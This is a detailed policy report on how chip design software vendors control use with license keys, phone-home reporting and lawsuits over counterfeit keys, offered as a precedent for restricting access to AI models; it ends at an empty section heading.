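# License keys for chip design software as a precedent for restricting AI capabilities

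## How license keys came to control chip design software

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, along with some specialized hardware, that engineers use to design and check chips and circuit boards. Vendors have controlled its use with license keys since the late 1980s. A license key is a file or code from the vendor that lets named features of a program run for a set number of users until a set date. Customers keep the software on their own machines, but the licensed features will not run without a valid key. Governments later denied chip design software to particular companies by forbidding vendors to supply them with new keys. Since 2023, AI developers and governments have been trying to restrict access to powerful AI models, and license keys offer nearly four decades of experience with a similar kind of control.

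### What the software does and who sells it

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, far too many for anyone to place by hand. Engineers write a description of what the circuit should do, in a language that looks much like program code, and electronic design automation (EDA) tools help turn it into a layout that a factory can manufacture. A simulator runs the description to expose mistakes in its logic. A synthesis tool converts it into a network of standard logic gates, and layout tools give every gate a position on the silicon and wire the gates together. Timing tools calculate whether signals will arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. Before manufacture, other programs check the finished layout against the factory's rules.

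Chip firms have no practical alternative to these tools. A company cannot patch a wiring error after manufacture like a software bug. It has to pay for new masks, the stencils the factory uses to print the circuit, and wait months for new chips. The factory supplies a process design kit (PDK), the data files that design software needs to produce a design the factory can make. These files can also restrict a customer to one vendor's software. Under Siemens' *Electronic Design Automation Supplemental Terms* (2023), two languages for expressing manufacturing rules are Siemens trade secrets, and a customer may use files containing them only with Siemens EDA software.

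Three companies sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence Design Systems, both based in California, and Siemens EDA, a unit of the German industrial group Siemens. Siemens EDA was an independent American company called Mentor Graphics until Siemens bought it in 2017, and Siemens' *End-User Support Terms* still identifies the subsidiary as Mentor's successor. Synopsys has grown by buying smaller vendors, and a single program now handles the keys for dozens of product lines that once had their own licensing programs. The sample start-up log in Synopsys's licensing guide for customers lists about fifty of these product lines. A customer in a dispute with Synopsys therefore risks losing a large part of its toolset at once.

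### From one machine to a shared pool

The simplest way to license a program is to tie it to one computer. This is called a node-locked license, and vendors still sell it. Sometimes the lock is a dongle, a small device that the customer plugs into the computer and can move to another one. This arrangement is wasteful for expensive engineering software. An engineer may need a timing tool for only two hours in a week, and the license sits idle the rest of the time on a machine that nobody else can use.

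FLEXlm, short for Flexible License Manager, removed that waste by letting licenses "float". A customer bought a number of seats, and anyone on its network could take a free one. Twenty engineers who rarely needed the tool at the same time could share five seats. In *What is FlexLM?*, Revenera, which now owns the product, credits it to Globetrotter Software in the late 1980s, and the copyright notice displayed when the current version starts goes back to 1988. In *Welcome to FLEXlm*, the user manual for version 7.0, Globetrotter called the product the de facto standard and said more than 2,000 software vendors used it.

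The product has since changed owners and names. Macrovision bought Globetrotter in 2000, renamed itself Acresso in 2008 and became Flexera in 2009. Since 2020 a Flexera division called Revenera has sold the system as FlexNet Publisher, though many engineers still call it FLEXlm. The EDA companies built their own licensing systems on it. Synopsys based version 11.1 of its licensing software, Synopsys Common Licensing, on FLEXnet, and Cadence (2023) includes FlexNet settings in the manual for its own license manager. Much of the EDA industry thus uses one locking mechanism, which each vendor adapts while keeping the inner details secret.

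A floating license is still tied to the machine that hands out the seats. Its geographical limits are mostly set by contract. Synopsys' *End-User Software License and Maintenance Agreement* (2014), a template for its customers, restricts employees' use of the software to an agreed area. Employees who normally work in that area may also use the software from home, over a secure network, if they live within 50 miles of the area. A customer that wants to share seats across a continent or the world must buy that right separately. Siemens limits use to a single site unless the order names a larger territory. The technology can also narrow access. GLOBEtrotter Software, for example, printed a sample key that worked only for a range of internet addresses. But the basic mechanism counts seats and checks a machine's identity, without establishing who is using the software or what chip that person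 is designing.

### How a license check works

The customer first chooses a computer to run the license server, the program that reads the license key and grants or refuses each request to run the software. The customer then sends the vendor that computer's host identifier, to which the key will be tied. The identifier is often the hardware address of the network card, but on rented cloud machines Synopsys does not accept that address and requires another identifier, usually that of the virtual machine. Siemens also wants the server's make and model on orders for floating licenses under a European academic scheme.

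The vendor then generates the key and sends it over. At Synopsys the customer requests it through a website, and the company's system e-mails the file. It is plain text that anyone can open. A simplified version for an invented timing tool might look like this:

```
SERVER    designhost     0A1B2C3D4E5F
FEATURE   timing_check   version 5.0   expires 31-dec-2027   seats 4   key 9F27C0...
```

The first line holds the server's name and its host identifier. The second names the licensed feature and gives the terms of its use. The vendor computes the string at the end from the other entries on the line and the host identifier, so if a customer changes the 4 to 40, the string no longer matches and the server rejects the line. Customers may edit a few harmless entries, such as the server's name and the network port it uses. They may also copy the file as often as they like, since a copy is useless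 on a computer with a different identifier. Because the scheme depends on the host identifier, people who wanted unpaid copies of the software later set about duplicating that identifier.

When an engineer opens the timing tool, the following happens, in the sequence that GLOBEtrotter Software laid out:

1. A licensing module inside the tool finds the address of the license server.
2. The module contacts a general license manager on that server and names the vendor whose software the engineer wants to run.
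3. The manager replies with the location of that vendor's own licensing program, which runs on the customer's server alongside it.
4. The module connects to the vendor's program and requests a seat.
5. The vendor's program checks its count of free seats and sends back a grant or a denial.
6. The module opens the feature or keeps it closed.

All these messages stay on the customer's network. The vendor wrote the software at both ends of the exchange but takes no part in it. A node-locked license without a seat limit needs no server, because the tool reads the key file directly.

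Suppose the invented key above belongs to a small design firm. At nine, four engineers open the timing tool and take all four seats. A fifth engineer tries at ten, and the server refuses her request because no seat is free. If the firm has switched on queueing, which both Synopsys and Cadence support, her request waits in line instead. At eleven, a colleague closes the tool and she gets his seat. If he had gone to lunch with the tool still open, an idle time-out like the one Cadence describes could have freed the seat for her.

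On January 1, 2028, all four of the same firm's seats are free, but the server denies every license request because the key has expired. The vendor doesn't have to do anything that day, because the server checks the date in the key file against its own clock.

Vendors can loosen these rules for customers they trust. FLEXlm's overdraft setting allows a certain number of users beyond the paid limit. With an overdraft of one, the fifth engineer would have started work at ten like everyone else, and Globetrotter's reporting tool would have recorded the excess. A vendor can also count several windows opened by the same person on the same machine as one seat.

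License systems also tolerate failures. A customer can spread the license server over three machines, and the seats stay available while two of them are running. If the vendor's licensing program stops, all users lose their licenses, but GLOBEtrotter Software noted that this "does not mean the applications suddenly stop running". Users normally get their seats back when the program restarts, though a tool may shut itself down if the outage lasts. A chip simulation can run for days, so a license system that stopped such a job at every network fault would cost customers more than most piracy costs the vendor.

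### What a vendor can do after issuing a key

Once a key is on the customer's server, the vendor's most dependable way to end access is the expiration date already written into the file. In Synopsys's sample file for customers, the key for PrimeTime, its timing tool, covers ten seats and runs from December 6, 2023 to December 5, 2026. A vendor that wanted to cut off this customer in January 2024 could have refused to issue another key, but the customer could have kept using its existing key for nearly three more years.

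Refusing renewal is therefore slow, but the vendor can do it without the customer's cooperation. Synopsys reserves the right to withhold keys from a customer that misses a payment, and it may reject a new order at its reasonable discretion. How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on how long the vendor lets each key run. Siemens' *Simcenter Software Supplemental Terms*, which cover simulation software outside EDA, allow the company to require new keys during a multi-year subscription, so a customer who has paid for three years may have to return to Siemens for a key before the three years are up. A vendor cannot use this method against a customer with a perpetual license, which never needs renewal. FLEXlm allows keys with no expiry date, and Siemens listed perpetual licenses among its EDA offerings in 2023.

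A vendor can still withhold updates and support, which affects the customer more over time. Siemens sells maintenance for its perpetual licenses separately. Synopsys maintains only the latest version of a product and the one before it, so a customer cut off from updates soon holds software that the company will no longer fix. A customer also needs a new key if a license server breaks down and its replacement has a different host identifier. Synopsys moves keys to new machines only for customers with current support, so a customer without support can lose the use of a key when the server fails, even if the key has not expired.

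Synopsys has used this renewal cycle to strengthen its own license controls. In *Important Notice* (2018), the company told customers that keys issued from December 10 of that year would contain new tamper-resistant cryptography that older license servers could not read. Tools already in use would be unaffected, and customers could keep their current license files. A similar change takes effect on December 7, 2026 for the chip design products of Ansys, an engineering software company that Synopsys acquired in 2025. According to Synopsys' *Ansys Semiconductor Licensing Change*, customers must install new license server software when their current keys expire, or when they buy products or move them to another machine. Until then, their existing setup will keep working. If Synopsys could switch off old keys at will, it could have set one date for everybody. That it twice waited for customers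 to return suggests that its leverage comes mainly from renewal, though it may also have wanted to avoid interrupting paying customers' work.

Revocation means ending access that the vendor has already granted, and the contracts provide for it. Under the 2014 Synopsys agreement, either side may terminate if the other breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within 15 days of written notice. The customer must then immediately stop using the software, return or destroy every copy, and certify in writing that it has done so. Synopsys can send auditors on five days' notice, normally no more than once a year. Enforcement depends on the customer's honesty and on the courts, because the key itself remains valid until its expiry date.

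The 2014 agreement, Synopsys' setup guide and Siemens' 2023 EDA terms do not describe any technical form of revocation, in which the vendor sends a signal that disables a working key on the customer's own server. Some licensing features come close. In FLEXlm, a vendor can issue a new key that cancels earlier ones, but the cancellation takes effect only when the customer installs the new key. A newer method keeps licenses in an encrypted store on the customer's machine, and the vendor can take them back from there. But Flexera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023) has the customer's license server start this process with a request, which the vendor's server then answers.

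The software may also send reports to the vendor. In its 2014 agreement, Synopsys disclosed that its products communicate with its servers to deliver updates, detect piracy and verify that customers are using the software only as their license keys allow. It promised to use this information to deliver updates and pursue infringers. In its 2018 general license agreement, Siemens reserved the right to embed a mechanism "solely to monitor and report usage". Such reports can help a vendor decide whom to take legal action against, but they don't stop the software from running.

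Isolated networks are the main obstacle to stronger controls. An unreleased chip design is among the most valuable things a chip company owns, and a company can protect it by keeping its design computers off the internet. The license check still works there because all its messages are local. An employee can carry in a key file by hand, and Flexera allows the messages that activate or return licenses to travel by other means when there is no network connection. But a shutdown signal from the vendor would never reach such a server. The vendor could instead make the software stop whenever it fails to hear from the vendor, but that would lock out paying customers who keep their computers offline for security. An expiry date needs no connection, which largely explains why the industry relies on it.

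A vendor has more control over software that it hosts. Synopsys' *Cloud Services Agreement* covers both tools that run in a cloud environment Synopsys provides and pay-per-use tools that customers install in their own cloud accounts. It calls the customer's right to use either kind "revocable", a word absent from the license grant in the 2014 agreement, and refers to Synopsys suspending a customer's use. Synopsys can cut off access to the hosted tools because they run on machines it controls and the customer has no copy. For tools in the customer's own account, Synopsys again depends on checks built into software that it has handed over.

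### What the keys earn

Vendors built this system to get paid, and it does that well, but they did not design it to keep dangerous tools from dangerous people. With a floating license, the customer pays for the largest number of people it wants working at once, so every refusal like the one the fifth engineer received gives the customer a small reason to buy another seat. Revenera advertises this use. Its reports show software companies which features a customer uses, how high its usage peaks and how often users are denied a license each day, and Revenera recommends using this information in conversations "at renewal time".

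Keys also let a vendor deliver a great deal of software and sell it piece by piece. Synopsys warns that a disk it ships may hold programs that the customer has not bought and cannot open with its keys. Synopsys' sample server log lists several separate PrimeTime features, including PrimeTime-SI and PrimeTime-ADV, as well as the synthesis tool Design Compiler and its options. Flexera gives the example of a product with three editions, whose demonstration and professional copies differ only in the features listed in the license. Some Siemens EDA licenses each cover a limited amount of computing power, for example a number of processor cores, and a customer that wants to finish a job faster combines several of them.

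When a subscription expires, the customer has to return to the vendor to keep using the tools, and a design team halfway through a chip can hardly switch to others that month. Letting maintenance lapse is expensive even with a perpetual license. A Synopsys customer that drops maintenance and later wants it back owes the fees for the whole period it went without, plus a reinstatement charge and the price of the new term, and Synopsys may still refuse. The cloud versions measure use more finely, through prepaid credits that customers spend as they use the tools.

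Because license keys pay for themselves, vendors apply them to ordinary paying customers everywhere and keep the system working. A government that wanted to cut off a particular chip company would only have to forbid vendors to issue that company's next key, without inventing a control or persuading anyone to install it. But the keys' commercial origin also makes them harder to use this way, because a vendor loses revenue with each key it refuses and has designed every part of the system to keep customers working.

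### The same question for AI models

AI developers distribute their models in two main ways, by releasing the weights or by hosting the model, much as chip design software can be installed or hosted. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so users never hold the weights and the provider can cut off access at any time. Fine-tuning and tool use may need their own limits. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behavior, which could include removing restraints its developer put there. Tool use is a model's ability to act through other software, such as a browser, a code runner or a security scanner. A vendor of chip design software gives the customer a complete program but keeps control through an expiring license key, which sits on a server the vendor does not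 own. The customer will also need new versions and support the following year. Which features of this system would carry over to AI models?

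## Piracy and the vendors' countermeasures, to 2022

Many vendors of chip design software once saw little risk of piracy, because they thought nobody could use such complex tools without the vendor's technical support. By 2009 they were less confident, and the EDA Consortium, then the industry's trade association, had begun an investigation. Scott Baeder, the Cadence engineer who chaired its anti-piracy committee, attributed the growing concern to advances in the software and to access to chip manufacturing.

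### What the industry knew

Several outside companies worked on the investigation. Arxan, a software security firm, searched the internet for pirated copies of a sample of members' products and studied how often people downloaded them. V.i. Labs presented a way of detecting unlicensed users, which some members had already used to recover lost revenue. S.A.F.E., a specialist in software theft, examined weaknesses in the tools and vendors' lost revenue. Baeder briefed the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, a US military college, in case piracy had implications for national security. The consortium promised its final reports only to members, and its public announcement contained no figures.

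The investigation covered both intentional and unintentional piracy, and the consortium noted that some people do not know their copy is pirated. Jaswinder Ahuja, a Cadence vice president, told the trade magazine Electronics For You that a design team might also accidentally use one host identifier more than once, and so run more software than its license allows. Other misuse was deliberate. Some of the small Indian design firms the magazine interviewed admitted to "occasional" use of commercial tools without paying. One explanation, which the industry blogger Chakraborty (2011) heard from an acquaintance, is that a company may need Synopsys's timing tool, PrimeTime, only a few times before it releases a design, and not afterwards. Floating licenses, which let colleagues share a seat, do little for a small firm that needs an expensive tool for a week.

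Estimates of the scale of piracy vary in what they measure, and none comes with a published method. The consortium's anti-piracy committee put pirated licenses at 30 to 40 percent of all EDA software use, according to TTI (2020), an electronics distributor. The consortium changed its name to the ESD Alliance in 2016, so the estimate is probably several years older than TTI's article. As a share of use, it is also a poor guide to lost sales, because some of those users would have gone without the tool rather than pay for it.

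In 2019, Synopsys's director of license compliance, Norman Kelly, told a court that the company was losing "hundreds of millions of dollars" to piracy every year. He linked the loss to customers who asked him why they should pay for software they could get free elsewhere. In another lawsuit that year, Synopsys put the loss at $500 million a year, according to Xensam's *Synopsys Sues Multi-National Company for Piracy & Deploying Software Out of Region* (2019). Synopsys offered both figures to support requests for court orders, so it had a reason to give high figures. The judge who received Kelly's statement accepted that piracy harmed the company but called such losses "difficult—if not impossible—to quantify".

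Broader figures are even less useful. The chip industry association SEMI, which the ESD Alliance had since joined, has cited billions of dollars a year, but in 2023 it applied that figure to the whole software industry. IDC's *2007 global piracy study* put China's piracy rate at 82 percent, but left out software that runs on servers, where chip companies do much of their design work. *SmartFlow's Ted Miracco* (Aycinena and Miracco, 2017) reported that about a dozen industry executives had said piracy significantly affected their companies' growth. Miracco runs a company that sells anti-piracy tools, and he had met the executives at an event it held. Piracy worried the vendors enough for them to cooperate against it, but its extent is unknown.

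### The weak point in the host identifier

License keys protect the software only if no two servers share a host identifier. When it announced a joint effort against piracy, SEMI (2020) acknowledged that pirates could clone a machine's identifier and use more licenses without paying for them. Sashi Subramanian of Cadence, who led the technical work, told Smith (2022), in *ESD Alliance Combats Piracy*, that the possibility of cloning had become "well-known".

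The small design firm described earlier has paid for four seats. If a second server passes for the first, each will hand out four seats. Each server correctly counts the seats it issues but not those issued by the other, so eight engineers can work at once.

Cloning lets a paying customer get more use from a genuine key than it paid for. A company with no license needs a counterfeit key, and Synopsys tried to make those harder to produce by introducing a tamper-resistant format in December 2018. The change did not alter existing tools, so it presumably did little about copies already in circulation. Synopsys was still detecting counterfeit keys six months later.

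### Phone-home reporting

Counterfeit keys and cloned servers pass the license check, so vendors look for them through phone-home reporting, in which the software sends reports back to the vendor. Vendors can compare these reports with their records of who has paid and investigate when a report comes from a company that has no license.

The reports mainly identify machines and their users. Some Cadence products require customers to keep a connection open to a Cadence server, which can receive a computer's name, hardware address and internet address, according to Vondran Legal, a law firm that defends companies in software disputes. In a case against the University of Rhode Island, Synopsys (2021) alleged that it had linked particular user names and hardware addresses to counterfeit keys. Ansys software has a built-in detection system that sends a detailed report when it identifies unlicensed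 use, according to Xensam's *Ansys Software’s Embedded Anti-Piracy Technology Discovers Pirated Software* (2020). Vendors have reason to leave customers' work out of these reports, since a chip company would be unlikely to accept software that sent its designs to an outsider. Altair promises in its *Software Security Measures*, which apply to related engineering software, that the data will not include anything customers create or use in the program.

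A report of this kind reaches the vendor only after someone has used the software, so it cannot prevent that use. In June 2019, Synopsys began to detect unlicensed use at AzurEngine, a chip startup in San Diego. By that August, Synopsys said its data showed more than 15,000 uses of counterfeit keys, according to an order in *Synopsys, Inc v. AzurEngine Technologies, Inc et al* (2019) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California.

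Isolated design networks send no reports, and a report that does arrive may not show who is to blame. AzurEngine said a Chinese business partner had claimed to be providing it with properly licensed access. In the Rhode Island case, Synopsys argued that the evidence of unauthorized use existed only on the university's computers and asked the court to let experts copy and examine them. A vendor therefore has to follow up a report with letters, negotiations or a lawsuit, all of which take time.

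The software could in principle block misuse as well as report it. Revenera, which owns FLEXlm, now lets vendors automatically restrict a program's functions when the software detects tampering or overuse. But a false alarm could stop a paying customer's work days before a chip has to go to the factory. Vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid automatic restrictions.

### Why a vendor may prefer a sale to a block

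An additional user costs a software vendor almost nothing. A vendor that blocks an unlicensed user earns nothing if that user gives up or switches to a cheaper tool, but if it leaves the program running and identifies the user, it can demand payment. The user has already shown a need for the product and may be in the middle of a project that depends on it. AzurEngine told the court that even a two-week suspension could mean "major delays, missed milestones, and significant costs". A company in that position has a strong reason to settle. The judge ordered AzurEngine to stop using the software but noted that it could still buy a license.

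Revenera (2025) openly encourages software companies to treat data on infringement as "a pipeline of qualified leads". Its system can wait until unlicensed use reaches a certain threshold before reducing the program's functions or telling the user to contact support. This is advertising, so it is better evidence of what Revenera thinks vendors want than of what chip design vendors do. But chip design vendors seem to think similarly. Members of the EDA Consortium were using detection to recover revenue by 2009, and a Synopsys job description quoted by Vondran Legal includes analyzing accounts to choose candidates for anti-piracy action.

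However, vendors can't tolerate piracy indefinitely. If unlicensed use becomes common knowledge, honest customers ask why they should pay, as in Kelly's account, and demand discounts. They also have to compete with companies that get the same tools for nothing. So a vendor may let one unlicensed user continue for a while, but it needs to make piracy risky in general.

Detecting unlicensed use after the fact is much less useful to a government that wants to deny tools to a particular company than it is to a vendor. A vendor that discovers unlicensed use after a year can still demand a year's fees, but the government cannot undo the design work that the company did in that year.

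### A common way to identify servers

In August 2020, the three largest vendors, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor (now Siemens EDA), agreed to work together on the cloning problem. The ESD Alliance managed the work, which became the SEMI Server Certification Protocol. The protocol would give each customer's license server a unique identity that is harder to duplicate than a single host identifier. Arun Venkatachar of Synopsys said at the time that other parts of the software industry already had anti-piracy technology and that EDA needed to catch up. Subramanian later said the group had looked for an existing solution to its problem and found none.

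Each vendor writes its own software to follow the protocol, which specifies which characteristics of a server the software should collect and combine into a "fingerprint", according to SEMI's *Task Force Organization Form* (2022). The vendor then activates only servers that it has authorized. The objective stated in the form is to make sure that customers do not use more copies than they have paid for, so the protocol is less help against tampered copies of the tools, which Revenera lists as a separate risk.

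Subramanian named three constraints on the design:

- It could not interfere with business continuity or with customers' arrangements for keeping licenses available when a machine fails.
- It had to work on isolated networks, on the customer's own physical or virtual machines, and in the cloud.
- It had to add as little work as possible for the customer.

These requirements make the project's aim harder to achieve. A customer may reasonably keep a spare license server to replace one that fails, and the protocol has to distinguish that spare from a pirate's clone. Virtual machines complicate this because customers can legitimately move them between physical computers, which changes some of the characteristics that might identify them. An isolated server also cannot check with the vendor whether a copy of it is running elsewhere.

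Customers had a say in how the vendors handled these problems. A user group of engineering software managers supported the project from the start, partly because its members did not want to compete with companies that stole licenses. In March 2023, Cohen wrote in *Newly Formed License Server Certification Task Force* that representatives of major customers had contributed to the protocol and approved its deployment by their suppliers. A government can impose export controls over customers' objections, but the vendors wanted a control that their best customers would agree to install.

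Progress was slow. SEMI (2021) announced that the protocol was complete and that all three vendors had approved it and intended to use it, but in August 2022 Subramanian described it as a finished first draft. The group was still considering whether to provide a sample implementation, and SEMI was working out how to license the document and make it an official standard.

SEMI (2023) then began licensing the protocol and said that "several large EDA companies" were implementing it, without naming them. The official standard shows less sign of progress. SEMI's *Traceability NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025) list no vote or other activity on the protocol at the responsible committee's February meeting, and the June minutes list none either. The task force may have worked on it between meetings.

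Outsiders also cannot easily tell how widely the vendors have adopted the protocol. The setup instructions for the 2024 version of Synopsys's license server still tie each key to a host identifier and do not mention the protocol, though the company could be using it without documenting it. In December 2025, Revenera listed server cloning among the persistent risks for software companies and was selling its own identifier built from several machine fingerprints. No public figures show whether the protocol has reduced cloning.

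### Whether pirated tools can design advanced chips

Weak license keys would matter much less if a copied tool could not produce a chip that a factory would accept. *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, by Richardson and Aarne, discusses this possibility and was prompted partly by Huawei's 7 nm chip of 2023. (Fewer nanometers, or nm, indicate more advanced manufacturing.) It draws on Chinese online writers who say that pirating high-end tools is pointless because the tools are so closely connected to the factories.

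The argument starts from the factory's process design kit (PDK), which the factory updates as its process changes. Factories generally support only the latest version, and the software has to keep up, so a design made with an old copy of the software will fail to match the factory's current data. According to the article, PDK updates also verify the customer's software license, so a pirate would stand out. Richardson and Aarne estimate from the claims of four writers that updates come about once a month on average, though some factories may take three months. Tools for advanced processes change more often, and a pirate would have to copy them repeatedly.

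On this basis, they estimate that people working without a company's resources cannot use pirated tools for anything more advanced than the 28 nm process, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2011. If they are right, dependence on the factory protects the most advanced design software better than the license key does. AI model weights have no such protection, because a stolen model, though it may fall behind newer ones, needs no files from a factory and no outside approval of its output.

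The evidence for this limit is thin, however. It comes partly from online commentary and partly from the two researchers' own estimate, and they say a well-funded company might do better. They consider piracy the least likely explanation for Huawei's chip, but mainly because a company that sells abroad could be sued there.

AzurEngine's experience also counts against the claim that pirated tools are useless. The startup told the court that it was using Synopsys software as a "necessary and critical tool" in a multimillion-dollar chip project, while Synopsys said the keys were counterfeit. The software included programs for simulation, synthesis, layout and timing, which cover much of the design process. The court's order does not specify the manufacturing process or whether a factory accepted the finished design, so the case does not show what pirated tools can do for the most advanced chips.

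Much design work also comes before engineers need the factory's data, so an outdated PDK would not stop it. They can simulate a circuit's logic, for example, without knowing which factory will make the chip. A factory's license check might also miss a paying customer that had cloned its server to get extra seats, because that customer has a real license and can get the current PDK in the normal way.

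The check would work best against an outsider with no license and no relationship with the factory. Even then, the factory has to be willing to enforce it, and one that wanted the order badly enough could skip the check. Richardson and Aarne limit their claim to factories that care about software piracy, such as TSMC.

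## Lawsuits over counterfeit keys, 2015 to 2026

Vendors that cannot settle a piracy dispute by letter can sue the user. In the United States they rely mainly on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The court files from these lawsuits are the best public record of who gets caught using counterfeit keys and what it costs them.

### What section 1201 prohibits

Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's permission. In Synopsys's 2019 lawsuit against the startup AzurEngine, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California noted that every court to consider license-key systems like Synopsys's had treated them as access controls under this law.

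To win, a vendor has to show that copyright protects its software, that a technical measure controls access to it, and that the defendant circumvented that measure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2010 that the vendor does not also have to show copyright infringement, such as illegal copying, but another appeals court requires a link to infringement. A firm that has paid for four seats still circumvents the control if it opens a fifth with a counterfeit key, so its paid license is no defense. Separate provisions forbid making, importing or supplying tools for circumvention.

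Under section 1203, the vendor can sue for damages and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. It may choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving what it lost, and the judge sets the amount. This suits chip design vendors because they can rarely measure their losses, but their phone-home reports count individual uses. If a court treats each recorded use as a separate act, statutory damages for a thousand uses would total between $200,000 and $2.5 million, regardless of the software's price.

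### Ubiquiti, 2017 to 2019

In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Synopsys's allegations against Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment. Ubiquiti first approached Synopsys as a possible customer, and in September 2013 a Ubiquiti project leader, Ching-Han Tsai, said the company was interested in 21 licenses. That November, Synopsys granted a 90-day evaluation license for one program on two computers in San Jose. The following spring, a Ubiquiti subsidiary with an office in Taiwan got its own temporary keys, which expired within two to four weeks. Synopsys alleged that the subsidiary's employees began using counterfeit keys within days of receiving the real ones.

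Synopsys dated the first use of counterfeit keys to early 2014 but did not discover it until March 2016. It counted at least 39,000 uses, associated with at least 15 names. It sent a cease-and-desist notice in May 2016 and sued in February 2017, alleging that the use had continued after the notice.

In response, Ubiquiti accused Synopsys of breaking a nondisclosure agreement by concealing monitoring software in its tools. The monitoring software sent back employees' user names, internet addresses and the features they had opened. Ubiquiti also asked the court to declare that running the software, apart from any use of a counterfeit key, is not circumvention. This could greatly affect damages. If someone disabled the key check once and then ran the program a thousand times, a court that accepted Ubiquiti's view might find one violation instead of a thousand. In its early ruling, the court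 dismissed Synopsys's claim under a law against counterfeit labels and part of its racketeering claim, but let its circumvention and fraud claims go ahead.

The parties also disagreed about where the alleged violations had happened. Only 626 of the roughly 39,000 uses came from American internet addresses, and the rest from Taiwan, where Ubiquiti had installed the software on its servers. Synopsys replied that its phone-home data showed the server's location, and that an engineer in California could operate a server in Taiwan remotely. Tsai had done so at least some of the time. In January 2018, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared this to a dispute over a cable company's remote video recorders. In that case, an appeals court had held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, even though the company's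 server stored it. By the same logic, an engineer in California might be circumventing an access control in California even when the software runs in Taiwan. Beeler ruled only that Ubiquiti could not keep its Taiwanese computers out of the evidence merely because they were abroad. She did not decide where the alleged violations had happened.

Synopsys and Ubiquiti settled on January 17, 2019, nearly five years after the counterfeit keys allegedly first appeared. No court had decided whether Synopsys's allegations were true. Ubiquiti Networks (2019) reported that it had paid $18 million and accepted a permanent injunction against unlicensed use, without admitting liability. A week later, the Northern District of California court dismissed all the claims, including Ubiquiti's, and left each side to pay its own costs. The payment was about $460 per alleged use, near the low end of the statutory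 range, and about 6 percent of Ubiquiti's revenue for the previous quarter.

### InnoGrit and AzurEngine, 2019

InnoGrit, a chip company, had a Synopsys license for use in China. Synopsys accused it of circumventing the license controls to use the software in California as well. In June 2019, a judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. *DMCA injunction against company accused of importing Iranian cracking tools*, by the legal blog Internet Cases, attributes the ruling largely to forensic evidence from InnoGrit's computers. They held files from foreign piracy websites, and 11 machines in the United States showed signs of tampering. The judge found that Synopsys was likely to prove both circumvention and the illegal import of circumvention tools. The blog does not give dates for the first unlicensed use or its discovery.

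In the AzurEngine case, Synopsys obtained a preliminary injunction on August 15, about two months after it first detected unlicensed use. The order does not give the date AzurEngine began using the software, so the delay before detection is unknown. The startup's engineers worked in the United States but reached the software through servers in China, so AzurEngine argued that American law did not apply. The judge called this argument a "red herring" and quoted a warning from an earlier decision that large-scale pirates could otherwise escape liability just by putting their servers abroad.

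AzurEngine's belief that its Chinese partner had supplied a valid license did not help it, since even a licensed customer may not use counterfeit keys. The judge also refused to make Synopsys post a $1 million bond to cover any harm from a mistaken injunction, but he denied Synopsys's request to copy AzurEngine's computers immediately, partly because the startup had already taken steps to preserve evidence. It is unclear how either case ended.

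### Evidence in Beijing and a website in Vietnam

In May 2021, Cadence filed suit in California against the Swedish engineering company Syntronic and its subsidiaries, alleging that they had copied and used its tools without valid license files (*Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB*). Much of the dispute concerned the Beijing subsidiary's computers, which the court ordered it to bring to the United States for inspection. According to the court's June 2022 order, Syntronic objected that China's privacy law prohibited the transfer without the consent of current and former employees, who had refused. Judge Joseph Spero upheld his order, holding that an American court order falls under the Chinese law's exception for legal obligations, as eDiscovery Today explained in *PIPL Doesn't Prohibit Production of Computers, Court Rules* (2022). A Chinese court might read the law differently,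 which would leave a company facing two incompatible orders.

Synopsys has also sued an alleged supplier of counterfeit keys. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Phan Van Khanh*, another case in the Northern District of California, it accused a man in Vietnam of running a website that offered more than 3,000 pirated programs from many companies. Synopsys filed the suit on April 26, 2022, and obtained a restraining order on May 9. The site went offline around May 24. Because Khanh never responded to the suit, the judge entered a default judgment in July 2023 and issued a permanent injunction. By then Synopsys had dropped its request for money. For a vendor, closing a site that supplies many users may be more useful than winning damages from one of them, although it presumably does nothing about copies already downloaded.

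### The Sunlune award, 2024

Sunlune, a chip design company in Santa Clara, California, signed Synopsys's general license agreement in February 2023 and took a limited license for three programs that August. It used counterfeit keys to run more copies than it had paid for and to open a fourth program that its license did not cover, according to the November 2024 order in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Most of this use took place in the same month that Sunlune took the limited license. The judge inferred that Sunlune had intended from the start to gain unauthorized access.

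Synopsys sued in January 2024, so it must have detected the problem within about five months of the busiest period, compared with two years in the Ubiquiti case. Synopsys's own data showed more than 11,000 uses of counterfeit keys under seven user names. A forensic expert who examined copies of Sunlune's computers found more than 15,000.

The court quickly issued a restraining order, and Sunlune then agreed to a preliminary injunction. But the unauthorized use continued through April 2024, and the expert concluded that Sunlune had destroyed evidence. The company tried to defend itself without a lawyer, which federal courts do not allow corporations to do. After it missed a deadline to hire one, the court entered a default against it.

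The calculation of damages was simple:

11,000 acts × $2,500 per act = $27,500,000

The same acts would have cost Sunlune $2.2 million at the $200 minimum. The judge chose the maximum because she could not "conceive of a more egregious violation" of the law. Damages for all 15,000 acts would have been $37.5 million, but Synopsys had alleged only 11,000 in its complaint, and a default judgment may not exceed what the plaintiff demanded in its pleadings.

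The award is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Because Sunlune defaulted, the judge accepted Synopsys's allegations about its conduct as true. Nobody tested the evidence of Synopsys's expert in court or argued, as Ubiquiti might have at a trial, that the acts should be counted differently. There appears to be no public evidence that Synopsys has collected any of the $27.5 million, and Sunlune, which could not or would not pay for a lawyer, may not have the money.

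### Cadence against Yunjing, 2025 to 2026

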